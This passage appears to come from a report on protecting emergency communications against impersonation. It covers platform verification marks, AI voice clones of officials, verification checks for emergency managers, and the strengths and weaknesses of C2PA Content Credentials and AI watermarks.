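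Twitter introduced a grey "Official" label, withdrew it the same day, and then brought it back for some accounts. Fortune (2022) reported that the Associated Press had reviewed dozens of emergency agencies, from county to national level, and found none with the label.

The confusion got worse in April 2023, when Twitter removed the old blue marks from accounts that did not pay. *Removal of blue checks from high-profile accounts sows confusion on Twitter* (O'Brien and Foody, 2023) describes how, the morning after the change, fake accounts for Chicago's mayor and the city and state transportation departments announced that Lake Shore Drive, a major road, would close to private traffic. Their handles were slightly wrong and they had few followers, but they used the real accounts' photographs, descriptions and website links. The genuine accounts had no blue or grey mark either, so residents could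 not identify the fakes by looking for one. A missing mark is useful evidence of a fake only if nearly all genuine accounts have a mark.

Government bodies could apply for a free grey mark, but Twitter granted it unevenly. The National Weather Service's main account had one, but its branch in Mount Holly, New Jersey, did not, although people had relied on the branch's account during a tornado earlier the same month. Minneapolis waited about three weeks for a grey mark on its main account, and its health department still had none. The city's digital coordinator said Twitter's process had "never really been clear". *Twitter is a check mark mess* (O'Brien and Foody, 2023) reports that emergency officials in Washington State received a grey mark in the same month and said they would watch more closely for fakes.

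Washington's officials had already suggested other ways to recognise their account. StateScoop's *Musk’s changes create Twitter blues for government agencies* mentions two: the account had a link with the agency's .gov website, and government agencies tend to follow one another. A link is better evidence when it runs from the official website to the account. The Chicago fakes linked to the real home pages, which anyone can do, but their makers could not make the city's website link back to them. Likewise, a fake can follow every fire department in the state, so the useful check is whether those departments follow it.

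Route Fifty's *Twitter turmoil prompts agencies to plan for social media upsets* (2023) reported that Virginia's emergency agency relied on the relationship it had built with its followers before it had a verification mark. That relationship probably helps long-time followers recognise the account, but not tourists or people who receive a screenshot from a relative.

### The European fine

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission found three breaches, which Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, sets out by article:

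- Article 25(1) bans deceptive design. X sold "verified" status without meaningfully checking who was buying it, which gave a false impression of authenticity.
- Article 39 requires a public record of advertisements. X's record left out important details, including who had paid, and was hard to use.
- Article 40(12) gives researchers access to public data, which X did not effectively provide.

The Commission ordered X to propose corrections by set deadlines and could impose further penalties if it did not comply. Musk responded with a call to "Abolish the EU", and X blocked the Commission's advertising account, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

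X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case. The department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court. The department's objection is about who may regulate X, so it could succeed even if the check mark does mislead people.

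For emergency agencies, the fine came late, after X had been selling the mark for three years, and would fix only part of the problem. The breach was deception, so X could presumably comply by no longer presenting a paid mark as proof of identity. That would make it harder for impostors to pass as officials, but it would not give a county fire department a mark of its own.

### Web addresses and text-message names

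Only US government bodies can register a website name ending in .gov, and CISA checks applicants before approving them. Some local governments still use addresses ending in .com or .org, so a different ending does not prove that a site is fake. The .gov must come at the very end of the site's name, before the first single slash in the address bar. Anyone can put "gov" elsewhere in a site's name or in a social media handle, as the maker of @NWSGOV did.

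In July 2026 the FBI warned of AI-made videos in which one of its senior leaders seemed to invite fraud victims to file complaints online. The videos promoted a fake copy of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center website. Visitors to the fake site were prompted to enter their name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, and were then given a reference number. The FBI advised people to type the real address themselves, avoid sponsored search results and check for the .gov ending.

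The FBI also announced that the complaint center has no social media accounts, so any account in its name is fraudulent. People can apply a rule like this without judging whether a face or voice is real. A county needs social media in a flood, so it cannot adopt the same rule, but it could make narrower promises, such as never charging for a place in a shelter. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has similarly stated that its staff never ask the public for money by text message, Signal or WhatsApp.

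In many countries, the sender of a text message can replace the phone number with a name, and phones group messages under that name. A forged message from "County Alert" can therefore appear directly below last month's genuine one. Singapore has required organisations to register sender names since January 2023, and messages from unregistered names are labelled "Likely-SCAM". Such registers do not cover messaging apps, and a forger using a fake mobile mast can bypass the phone companies that enforce them.

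### Impostors who contact officials

In mid-June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Users type their own display names, so the .gov ending was not evidence that the account was official. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's assessment that the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts".

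Signal was a plausible choice because the Trump administration used it extensively, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. Three months earlier, senior officials had discussed strikes in Yemen in a Signal group that included Rubio and a journalist they had added by accident. A foreign minister who remembered this had little reason to be suspicious of Rubio using Signal.

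In May 2025 the FBI warned about AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior officials. It dated the campaign to that April, but by December it had traced such activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes the usual approach. An impostor texts the target, chats briefly about a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app. There the impostor may propose a meeting with the president, or ask for a passport copy, a bank transfer or an introduction to someone else. Some ask for a login code that lets them copy the target's contact list, which gives them more people to deceive and impersonate.

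Some impostors use an official's genuine account. In March 2026, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reported that Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of messaging accounts worldwide by posing as the apps' support staff. The intruders could read messages and send new ones in the owner's name. The FBI and CISA added that by June they were also asking for the recovery keys to Signal backups, which unlock old conversations. In a separate campaign, impostors persuaded people to authorise a malicious application on their Microsoft or Google accounts. Kapko (2026) explains in *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* that changing the password does not remove that access.

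Other recent impostors have mostly wanted money. Beltran (2026) reports in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise* that a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from one man. In Florida, scammers cloned the voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office, and left a resident a voicemail. They also used Moser's picture, according to Cole (2026) in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*. The Florida case is small, but it shows that forgers also impersonate officials who are not famous.

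Mexican prosecutors described a more elaborate scheme in October 2026. They accuse a former state treasurer and four others of calling politicians, officials and businesspeople while posing as the private secretaries of senior figures. The group then allegedly called or messaged as the senior figures themselves, asking for money, jobs or contracts. Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reports that the group allegedly also used AI voices to fake conversations between officials, which it sent to victims. A victim could therefore mistake one gang for several people who agreed with one another.

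None of these impostors is known to have tried to cancel a warning or redirect a fire crew, but their methods would suit both purposes. An emergency manager under pressure may also be easier to rush into acting than a foreign minister.

Official advice on spotting a voice clone is uneven. The FBI tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but concedes that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real voice. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) suggests listening for a flat tone and choppy sentences. Listeners studied by Barrington and colleagues often mistook clones for real voices, so this advice could easily lead people to trust a smooth fake. Both agencies also advise people to check the speaker's identity through a contact route they have already confirmed, which works however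 convincing the voice is.

### A cloned governor calls off an evacuation

Suppose the county orders its evacuation at 2 pm, when engineers think the dam could fail in about three hours. At 2:20 an impostor posing as the governor's chief of staff texts the emergency manager and tells him to expect a call. At 2:25 the same impostor calls him, using a clone of the governor's voice and faking the number of the governor's office. The caller says that state engineers have inspected the dam and found it safe, that people are crashing on Hill Road, and that the manager must cancel the evacuation at once.

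The manager should be very confident in the call before he obeys it. Suppose again that staying below a failing dam is fifty times as bad as a pointless drive, and let q be the chance that the call is genuine and the dam is safe. Cancelling at once is better than keeping the order only if q > 50(1 − q), so q must exceed 50/51, or about 98%. In the voice experiment, starting from even odds, hearing a voice that sounded real justified only about 63% confidence that it was real. The manager's familiarity with the governor's voice probably doesn't make up the difference.

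Four checks could help him. The delays below are guesses for a county whose phones still work.

| Check | Added delay | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared phrase | 15 seconds | A clone made from public recordings | A caller who has stolen the phrase |
| Call-back on a known number | 3 minutes | A faked caller number or a hijacked messaging account | An accomplice who answers the known number |
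| Second approver | 4 minutes | One person's panic, mistake or bad faith | A caller who convinces both people |
| Written log | 1 minute | A repeat attempt on the next shift | The first attempt, if nobody reads the log in time |

The manager first asks for the shared phrase. A Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack with a personal question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. A phrase agreed in advance is more reliable, because a forger might find the answer to a personal question online. The governor and the manager should agree on the phrase face to face and replace it after each use. If they send it over Signal, anyone who later steals a recovery key may be able to read it. The real governor might forget the phrase, so a wrong answer should lead to the next check.

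Next he hangs up and calls the state's emergency duty desk, using the number printed in the county's plan. He doesn't call the number in the chief of staff's text, because the forger would answer it, and he doesn't reply through the same app, because an intruder may control the account. If the public network is jammed, he needs a radio or a dedicated line.

The second approver is most useful if she checks something the first did not. If she only listens to the same call, the cloned voice may fool her too. She could instead ring the dam and ask whether water is still coming through, which tests the caller's claim rather than the caller's identity. If the leak is getting worse, the evacuation should continue even if the caller is the real governor, because the governor may have bad information.

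The log records the time, the displayed number, the exact request and who checked it. The log does little to stop the first call. But if the manager sends each entry to the state duty desk straight away, the governor's staff will see a cancellation the governor never ordered and can warn other counties before the forger calls them.

The four checks take eight minutes and 15 seconds if done one after another, or a little over five minutes if the second approver rings the dam while the manager rings the state. When a cancellation is genuine, checking it keeps residents on the road a few minutes longer. Checking a call that orders an evacuation is riskier, because the water may already be moving. The manager could send buses and open shelters while he checks such a call, and if the dam's engineer confirms the danger, the manager doesn't need to establish who the caller was.

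A caller's apparent rank makes verification harder. A county employee, for example, has to hang up on someone who sounds like the governor and is demanding an immediate answer. The real governor could make that easier by signing the verification procedure in advance and telling county managers to follow it even when she calls.

The plan also has to cover a phone outage in which nobody can reach the state or the dam. If a call cancelling the evacuation can't be verified, the safer default is to leave the evacuation in force. The drawback is that if the call was genuine, 4,000 people will spend a night away from home because the governor could not prove her identity.

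## Content Credentials and watermarks on official and synthetic media

An emergency manager can check a suspicious call by hanging up and ringing the governor's office, but the couple below the dam can't do that with a video a neighbour has forwarded, so it would help if the file carried evidence of its origin. Two technologies can provide some. Content Credentials are signed records of where a photo, video, recording or document came from and how people edited it, and officials can use them to show that a message is theirs. Watermarks are signals hidden in the picture or sound. Several AI companies add them to what their generators produce, which helps expose some fakes.

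The standard for Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard is also called C2PA.

### Making and checking a credential

Suppose the governor records a two-minute video on her phone, telling the town to leave by Hill Road. If the phone supports the standard, it attaches a credential roughly as C2PA describes in a public explainer:

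1. The phone writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the time, the device, any edits and any use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the video, just as the county's alert software does for a warning.
3. It combines the video's hash with hashes of the assertions in one record, called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches for the holder of that key.
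5. It stores the whole package, called a manifest, inside the video file.

As with a signed alert, if a forger dubs in "Valley Road", the hashes no longer match, and he can't sign a corrected claim without the key.

The viewer's software works backwards through these steps. It looks for the manifest, checks the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares a fresh hash of the video with the signed one. It may also find a timestamp from an outside service, which is meant to show that the certificate had not expired when the phone signed.

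C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three possible results of checking a file. "Trusted" and "valid" both mean that the record is intact, but only "trusted" means that the signer is on C2PA's trust list. "No Content Credentials found" covers both files that never had a record and files that lost theirs. A resident could easily misread "valid". A forger can create a key and certificate, sign a deepfake of the governor, and get a valid result, because nobody has altered the file since he signed it.

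The signer behind a trusted result may be a phone maker or a software company, because the core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions. The couple would need to see that the governor's office had signed the video and that someone reliable had verified the office's identity.

The office's signature, like the signature on an official alert, shows who signed the content, not whether it is true. If the governor's staff caption the video "Valley Road" by mistake and then sign it, the credential will pass every check. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so a credential can't help people who already think the signer is lying.

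### From the governor's phone to a neighbour's screen

The governor's video may pass through several hands before the couple see it, and each copy supports a different conclusion.

| Copy of the video | State of the record | What software can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original on the governor's phone | Complete | This kind of phone signed the file, and the protected parts have not changed |
| Captioned version on her office's website | Complete, with edits listed | Her office signed this version, if the credential identifies the office |
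| Copy on a platform that strips records | Missing | Nothing from the file alone, though a watermark may lead to the record |
| Neighbour's recording of a screen | Missing, or a new one from the neighbour's phone | At most, that the neighbour's phone filmed something |

A signature on the first copy doesn't prove that the governor stood in front of the phone. If someone points a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen, the camera "will honestly sign that it captured the image", as AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* puts it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen, but as of December 2026 only for still photographs.

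Phones are also easier to attack than a well-guarded data centre. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded that an ordinary camera or recorder without a connection cannot provide high-confidence credentials. This is a drawback in a disaster, when the sheriff may have to record his order on a deputy's phone with no signal. The researchers want device makers to keep the signing process in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can reflect how secure the device was when it signed, so software could in principle show this to viewers.

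Back at the governor's office, staff add captions and a sign-language interpreter. Their editing program writes a new manifest that lists these changes and names the original video as an ingredient. The program also checks the original's credential and records the result. Viewers have to rely on that record because the finished file usually won't contain the original footage, so they can't repeat the check. If someone crops the video in software that doesn't support credentials, the office can still sign the cropped version to vouch for it.

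The signed version on the office's website is the best copy a resident can find because it has two independent signs of its origin, the credential and the .gov address. An intruder who controls the website but not the signing key could post a fake but couldn't sign it as the governor's office. The office therefore gains some protection by keeping the key off the computers that run its website and social media accounts.

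Then a resident uploads the video to a platform that discards the manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths also remove it. C2PA acknowledges in its security notes that the standard doesn't protect against complete removal. The software now cannot distinguish the stripped copy of the governor's genuine order from a deepfake that never had a credential.

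Finally, a neighbour films the video off a television and sends the clip to the couple. If her phone signs recordings automatically, the clip may get a trusted result, with the correct time and phone model. That result isn't evidence that the governor's video is real, because a clip of a deepfake filmed the same way would get it too.

### Finding a lost record

C2PA addresses stripping by keeping a copy of the manifest in an online database and giving software two ways to find it. The first is a watermark. Before publishing the video, the governor's office makes tiny changes to the picture or sound that encode an identification number. The software reads the number from a stripped copy and looks up the manifest. Engineers design these watermarks to survive screenshots and re-recording, but a watermark can hold only a little data, and attackers can sometimes remove or copy it.

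The other way is a fingerprint, which is a looser kind of hash. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but similar pictures produce similar fingerprints, much as a music app can identify a song from a noisy sample. The office stores the fingerprint with the manifest, and the software later computes the stripped copy's fingerprint and searches for a match. This requires no change to the video, but different videos can match by accident.

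Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that software might get from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Twenty justified high confidence, either because the file still had its manifest and everything matched, or because the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint alone never justified high confidence.

If a platform removes the manifest but leaves the governor's video untouched, the hash still matches and the software can confirm the full video. This is uncommon because platforms usually compress video, which changes the hash. The software can then show that the copy resembles something the office signed, but not whether the platform compressed it or a forger altered it.

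Lip-sync fakes make this ambiguity dangerous. A forger could change only the governor's mouth and voice in a real video so that she appears to cancel the evacuation. Most of the picture would be the same, so the watermark might survive and the fingerprint might match. A poorly designed checking tool would then link the fake to the governor's genuine credential. A better tool would show the resident the original video alongside the fake. In the original, the governor tells residents to leave by Hill Road, so the resident would recognize the forgery within seconds.

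Recovery also needs an internet connection and a working database. Young and colleagues list attacks that overload a checking service, and note that someone could use one just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. An attacker could do this during an evacuation, which is extremely time-sensitive.

### Adoption in 2026

The first consumer camera with built-in credentials, Leica's M11-P, appeared in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone later added credentials to every photo from its own camera app, and in 2026 Google was extending this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models, according to 9to5Google. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro, which signs photo data when a photo is taken. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed the feature. His organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project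 had begun building similar tools fifteen years earlier, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as false.

Support for Content Credentials is generally less advanced for video than for still photography, which is a problem when a governor gives a spoken order. The C2PA standard covers both recorded video and live streams. Television is harder still. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, 小寺 (2026) reported from an industry meeting in Tokyo that Japanese broadcasters cannot carry credentials in their broadcast signal. He also described how C2PA's role is shifting from spotting fakes to proving that genuine footage is real, with wartime Ukraine's public broadcaster as his main example.

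C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. But its formal testing programme, which began in June 2025, had approved only 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. Over 120 more companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. The count of approved products is more useful to an agency buying software, because C2PA warns that products it has not approved may not work together reliably.

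LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to C2PA (2026), but committee membership doesn't show how many videos get a label. Young and colleagues found that platforms take "vastly different approaches" to displaying the information. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported on an earlier two-week test of a browser extension that checks credentials. It called the extension mostly useless and blamed the patchy rollout.

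Governments have started signing their own material, mostly on a small scale. In 2024 the US Defense Department became the first federal agency to adopt Content Credentials, according to Adobe (2024), which sells software that supports them. Visitors to the department's public image library can click an icon on a photograph to see when and where it was taken. C2PA links to an example from disaster recovery, a photograph of California's governor joining federal and state leaders to launch a new phase of debris removal. Arizona's Secretary of State has run a pilot with official photographs. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial on some of its own content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*).

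Despite this record, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain published a joint paper in January 2025 promoting credentials, especially the "durable" kind with a watermark and fingerprint. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) states that the paper emphasises "the importance of widespread adoption". The paper is advisory, so counties don't have to follow it. The FCC has separately proposed requiring signatures on emergency messages, but this would not cover a video on a governor's website.

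### What a missing credential is worth

With adoption this patchy, a missing credential is very weak evidence of a fake. Suppose that 2% of genuine official videos still have their credentials when residents see them, and that fakes never have any. The couple think a video is equally likely to be real or fake, and then find no credential. The chance that it is genuine falls to

0.98 / (0.98 + 1) = 49.5%

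This is barely a change. If instead 95% of genuine official videos arrived with their credentials, finding that a video had none would reduce the chance that it was genuine to 0.05 / (0.05 + 1), or just under 5%.

Even then the couple should probably leave, because a 5% chance that the warning is real is still above the 2% or so that makes the drive worthwhile. So a missing credential could one day be good evidence of a fake and still be a bad reason to stay below a leaking dam. It would be a much better reason to ignore a video that cancels an evacuation, because trusting a fake cancellation is more dangerous than ignoring a real one.

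C2PA's advice on media without credentials is not entirely consistent. The explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media, and adds that the standard is not meant to create a two-tier system. The 2026 deployment guidance tells readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is reasonable for an office deciding whether to publish a picture, but residents in a flood need more specific advice.

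Young and colleagues expect people may grow more sceptical of unsigned content as credentials spread. If so, partial adoption could, for a time, lead people to reject more genuine warnings. For example, if a large state agency signed everything it published, residents would come to expect signatures, and a volunteer fire chief's unsigned warning, filmed on an old phone, would look fake.

### Failures under test

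In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They studied the specifications, several checking tools and the testing programme, and used formal methods, modelling the protocols mathematically and searching for ways to break them. They concluded that C2PA doesn't meet its own security goals and advised against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

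The researchers found that the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. They did this to an image, and the checking tools displayed the altered date without a warning. Suppose the governor signed a video last spring telling residents that the flood danger had passed and they could go home. Without making a deepfake, an attacker might give this genuine video a new timestamp and release it during today's evacuation.

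The researchers suggest putting the time inside the signed assertions. More simply, the governor can also say the date, time and place aloud at the start of every video, because editing those words changes the hash.

The researchers also changed a location. The standard lets a device leave some data outside the protected part of the file so that people can later remove private details, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS coordinates there. After the researchers edited the coordinates, an approved checking tool did not detect the change and showed the false location. A genuine video of one flooded valley could therefore appear to come from another.

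Photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The Content Credentials standard makes checking for revocation optional, out of concern for privacy, and allows only an online method, so residents without an internet connection can't check even if their software supports it.

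The Arizona pilot had the opposite problem, because a genuine image failed verification. The Secretary of State's office had taken signed photographs on the legislature's opening day. In the announcement *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day*, the office's partner, Truepic, told voters that valid credentials would assure them the content was authentic. One image passed the checks in January 2025 but failed in two common tools a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A failed check may lead residents to call a genuine official file fake. This matters more for a flood map or a standing safety video, which people may look up years later, than for an evacuation order, which is out of date within days.

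C2PA describes approval under the testing programme as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly, but Golaszewski and colleagues say the programme approves products without technical review and sets no security requirements for checking tools. The Nikon case supports their criticism, because both of the tools that contradicted each other had approval. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

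One of the study's authors works at the US National Security Agency, which had co-written the joint guidance promoting credentials fifteen months earlier. His involvement suggests that the criticism comes from people who want such a system to work, though it doesn't make the paper the agency's view.

An emergency agency should probably sign its videos but not tell residents that a credential proves whether a video is genuine. An attack on C2PA mostly leaves residents no worse off than they would be without credentials. The exceptions are when a genuine video's credential fails or a fake's credential passes. An agency can reduce the first risk by uploading a test video to every platform it uses and checking the result in several tools. It should do this well before the flood season and test its actual workflow, as C2PA advises buyers to do.

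### Watermarks that AI generators add

An AI provider adds a generator watermark when its model makes a picture, video or sound. Anyone who later finds the mark knows that the provider's tools were involved. Several laws now require AI providers to mark their output in some way.

The most widespread watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. By May 2026, Google had applied it to more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images the same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. OpenAI says it uses both credentials and watermarks because a credential can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

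The public can now check media for these marks with Google's SynthID Detector. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* states that the detector checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

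Before that, people needed to know which company's tool to try, and to some extent they still do. OpenAI's checker accepts images, audio and PDFs, but detects only signals from OpenAI's own products. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) shows how fact-checkers worked the day before the Google portal opened. The video showed a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. A general AI detector rated it 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checkers then uploaded one still from the video to OpenAI's checker, which found a SynthID mark. Google's Gemini chatbot could not have found it, because at the time it recognised only marks from Google's own tools.

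When a user asks Gemini whether an image is AI-made, the chatbot looks for the watermark and also applies its own reasoning, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A detected watermark is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's judgment of how the image looks, so a resident should check which of the two the answer is based on.

### What a hit proves

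In the bear video, the mark and the story led to the same conclusion. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, but this is too strong for official videos, because SynthID also marks genuine media that someone has edited with AI. If the governor's staff used an AI tool to remove wind noise or blur a licence plate, the checker would correctly report AI in a video of an order she really gave.

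Watermark checkers could flag genuine clips often enough to matter. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 clips of officials are genuine and 100 are fake, and that staff have edited 45 of the genuine clips with AI tools that leave a mark. If a checker finds the marks in all 45 of those clips and in 40 of the fakes, it will flag 85 clips. All 85 do contain a mark, but 45 of them, or 53%, are genuine statements by officials.

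An attacker can cause the same confusion deliberately. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone makes a trivial change to an authentic photograph with a generative tool, which adds a genuine AI watermark. A detector that reads only the watermark will then label the picture as AI-made or modified. Someone who wants people to ignore the evacuation could use this attack on a picture of the governor at the dam, erasing one cloud and posting the detector's result as proof of a hoax.

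A full credential would help here because it could show a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so viewers could see that the AI tool had altered a cloud and not the governor. For this reason, Young and colleagues want public tools to show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic experts. Google and OpenAI have nevertheless released public tools that report a watermark even when no credential survives. This is understandable because so many files lose their credentials, but residents must then interpret a result that specialists find ambiguous.

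As an easy precaution, emergency agencies can avoid using generative tools on any video that contains an order, including tools that only clean up the sound or background. A watermark detected in one of their videos would then show that someone outside the agency had altered it.

### What a miss proves

A miss is weaker still. The video might be genuine, or its maker might have used a generator without a watermark, or someone might have removed the mark. Suppose half of all fake official videos come from tools that add a mark, and that the checker finds it in eight out of ten of those. A miss then raises the chance that a video is genuine from 50% to

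1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%

That assumes forgers choose their tools at random. A forger who wants to make a town evacuate would pick a generator that doesn't watermark its output, perhaps an open model like the voice cloner Qwen3-TTS. Finding no watermark is therefore least reassuring when the forger is serious. Generator watermarks will mostly catch casual fakes, such as the tsunami waves people fabricated after the Pacific alerts of July 2025.

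Skilled people can also remove a mark. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed nearly all watermarks while doing little damage to the picture or sound. Public checkers can make this easier, because an attacker can keep altering a file and resubmitting it until the mark disappears. The study recommends safeguards such as several watermarks or unique keys before companies open their checkers to the public.

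### Who would look, and what they would conclude

Even a technically valid credential helps the couple only if they notice it and interpret it correctly. In its deployment guidance, C2PA acknowledges that most people won't know the standard and tells publishers to explain the small "Cr" icon in plain language beside the picture, but an evacuation is a poor time to learn what an icon means. Young and colleagues left detailed study of viewers' responses for later work and called for research-based rules so that platforms would display credentials consistently.

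A convincing experiment for emergency use would have to measure both how often people believe fake messages and how often they doubt genuine ones. Researchers could show residents of a flood zone a feed with a genuine evacuation order and a fake cancellation, and ask what they would do. Some participants would see the genuine video with a credential, and others would see it after a platform had stripped the credential. This comparison is essential because labels that helped people spot the fake cancellation but also made them doubt a genuine order that had lost its label might cause more deaths than they prevented. Asking people only whether they find a labelled video more trustworthy would not detect this problem.

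The researchers would also need to record who opened the credential. Inspecting one would be a new habit, and people already have easier ones, such as calling a relative or the town hall.

Credentials may therefore do the most good when reporters, platform staff and neighbouring agencies check them, because they can learn the tools in advance and have time to use more than one. Specialists' findings on Netanyahu's café video came out five days after he posted it. A newsroom that already had his office's certificate could have confirmed within minutes that the office had issued the file, though not what had happened in the café. Before reading a governor's evacuation order on air, a local radio station mainly needs to know that her office issued it. The couple could then hear the order in the car without opening the video.

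## Warning the public about a fake and correcting it in time

Authorities usually learn of a fake impersonating them after residents have seen it, so they have to contradict it in public rather than hold it for checking, as a radio station can with a suspicious recording. US officials faced this problem in November 2026, when false warnings of a national emergency, some in President Trump's name, spread during a series of real technical failures.

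### The blackout that was due on 17 November

The main rumour was that a nationwide blackout would begin on 17 November and last 90 days. Platt (2026), in *Nov. 17 blackout rumor, fact-checked*, traced the date and the 90-day figure to two unrelated announcements. On 16 September the FCC had announced a routine Emergency Alert System test for 17 November. In October Fox News had reported on FORTRESS America, a Pentagon programme under which military bases might have to run for at least 90 days without outside support.

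Then several systems did fail. Microsoft's services broke down between 12 and 14 November, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country. Bressner (2026), in *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today*, calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. Several banks had trouble on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network had trouble the next day. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, reports that officials described these as separate technical problems. The aviation agency, for example, blamed a contractor's work on a router in Arkansas.

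On 14 November an X account posted a screenshot of what looked like a message from Trump on his social network, Truth Social. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reproduces the text, which cites "new intelligence" and recommends stocking up on 90 days of food and water, withdrawing cash, and preparing for internet and phone outages. A day later, EconoTimes' *Viral Image Falsely Attributes Emergency Warning to Trump* (2026) reported that the screenshot had also circulated on Threads and Facebook. The forger could have made it without AI. The warning about outages was well chosen because people who expect to lose their phones have a reason to act before they check whether the message is real.

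There was also at least one deepfake, in which someone had altered Trump's voice and mouth in real footage so that he seemed to announce the blackout. The account that shared it was promoting cryptocurrency. Platt, relying on Snopes, dates the original footage to remarks on 2 November at the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, while Watford, relying on PolitiFact, dates it to a news conference on 9 November. They may be describing two different clips.

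### Noticing the fake and confirming it

*RESIST 3*, Pamment's guide for British government communicators, divides the work of dealing with false information into six steps, from recognising it to measuring whether the response helped. Pamment suggests that staff monitor keywords and hashtags rather than individual people. Britain's tax authority set up automatic alerts for certain journalists, newspapers and influencers, and for sudden rises in the number of posts. The alerts picked up a false claim that people selling their second-hand belongings would have to pay tax.

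Such software works best on public posts, but a fake video of a sheriff may spread mainly in neighbourhood chat groups. During a 2024 measles outbreak in the West Midlands, the UK Health Security Agency found false claims about vaccines by talking to people in the affected communities, and used online monitoring as a supplement. A county could ask its emergency call handlers to report repeated questions. If three callers in ten minutes ask whether the sheriff has cancelled the evacuation, staff should look for a fake video.

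Once staff find the video, they should call the sheriff on a number they already have and ask whether he said it. They should also ask whether the clip resembles anything he has recorded, because the original footage would be the most persuasive thing to publish beside a lip-sync fake.

Fact-checkers can also search the official record. Lead Stories searched Trump's Truth Social account and a website that archives his posts for the wording of the message attributed to him, and found it in neither. Its absence was good evidence of a fake because Trump puts most of his announcements in one place and other people keep copies. A sheriff who posts on Facebook one day and speaks to a local reporter the next has no comparable record.

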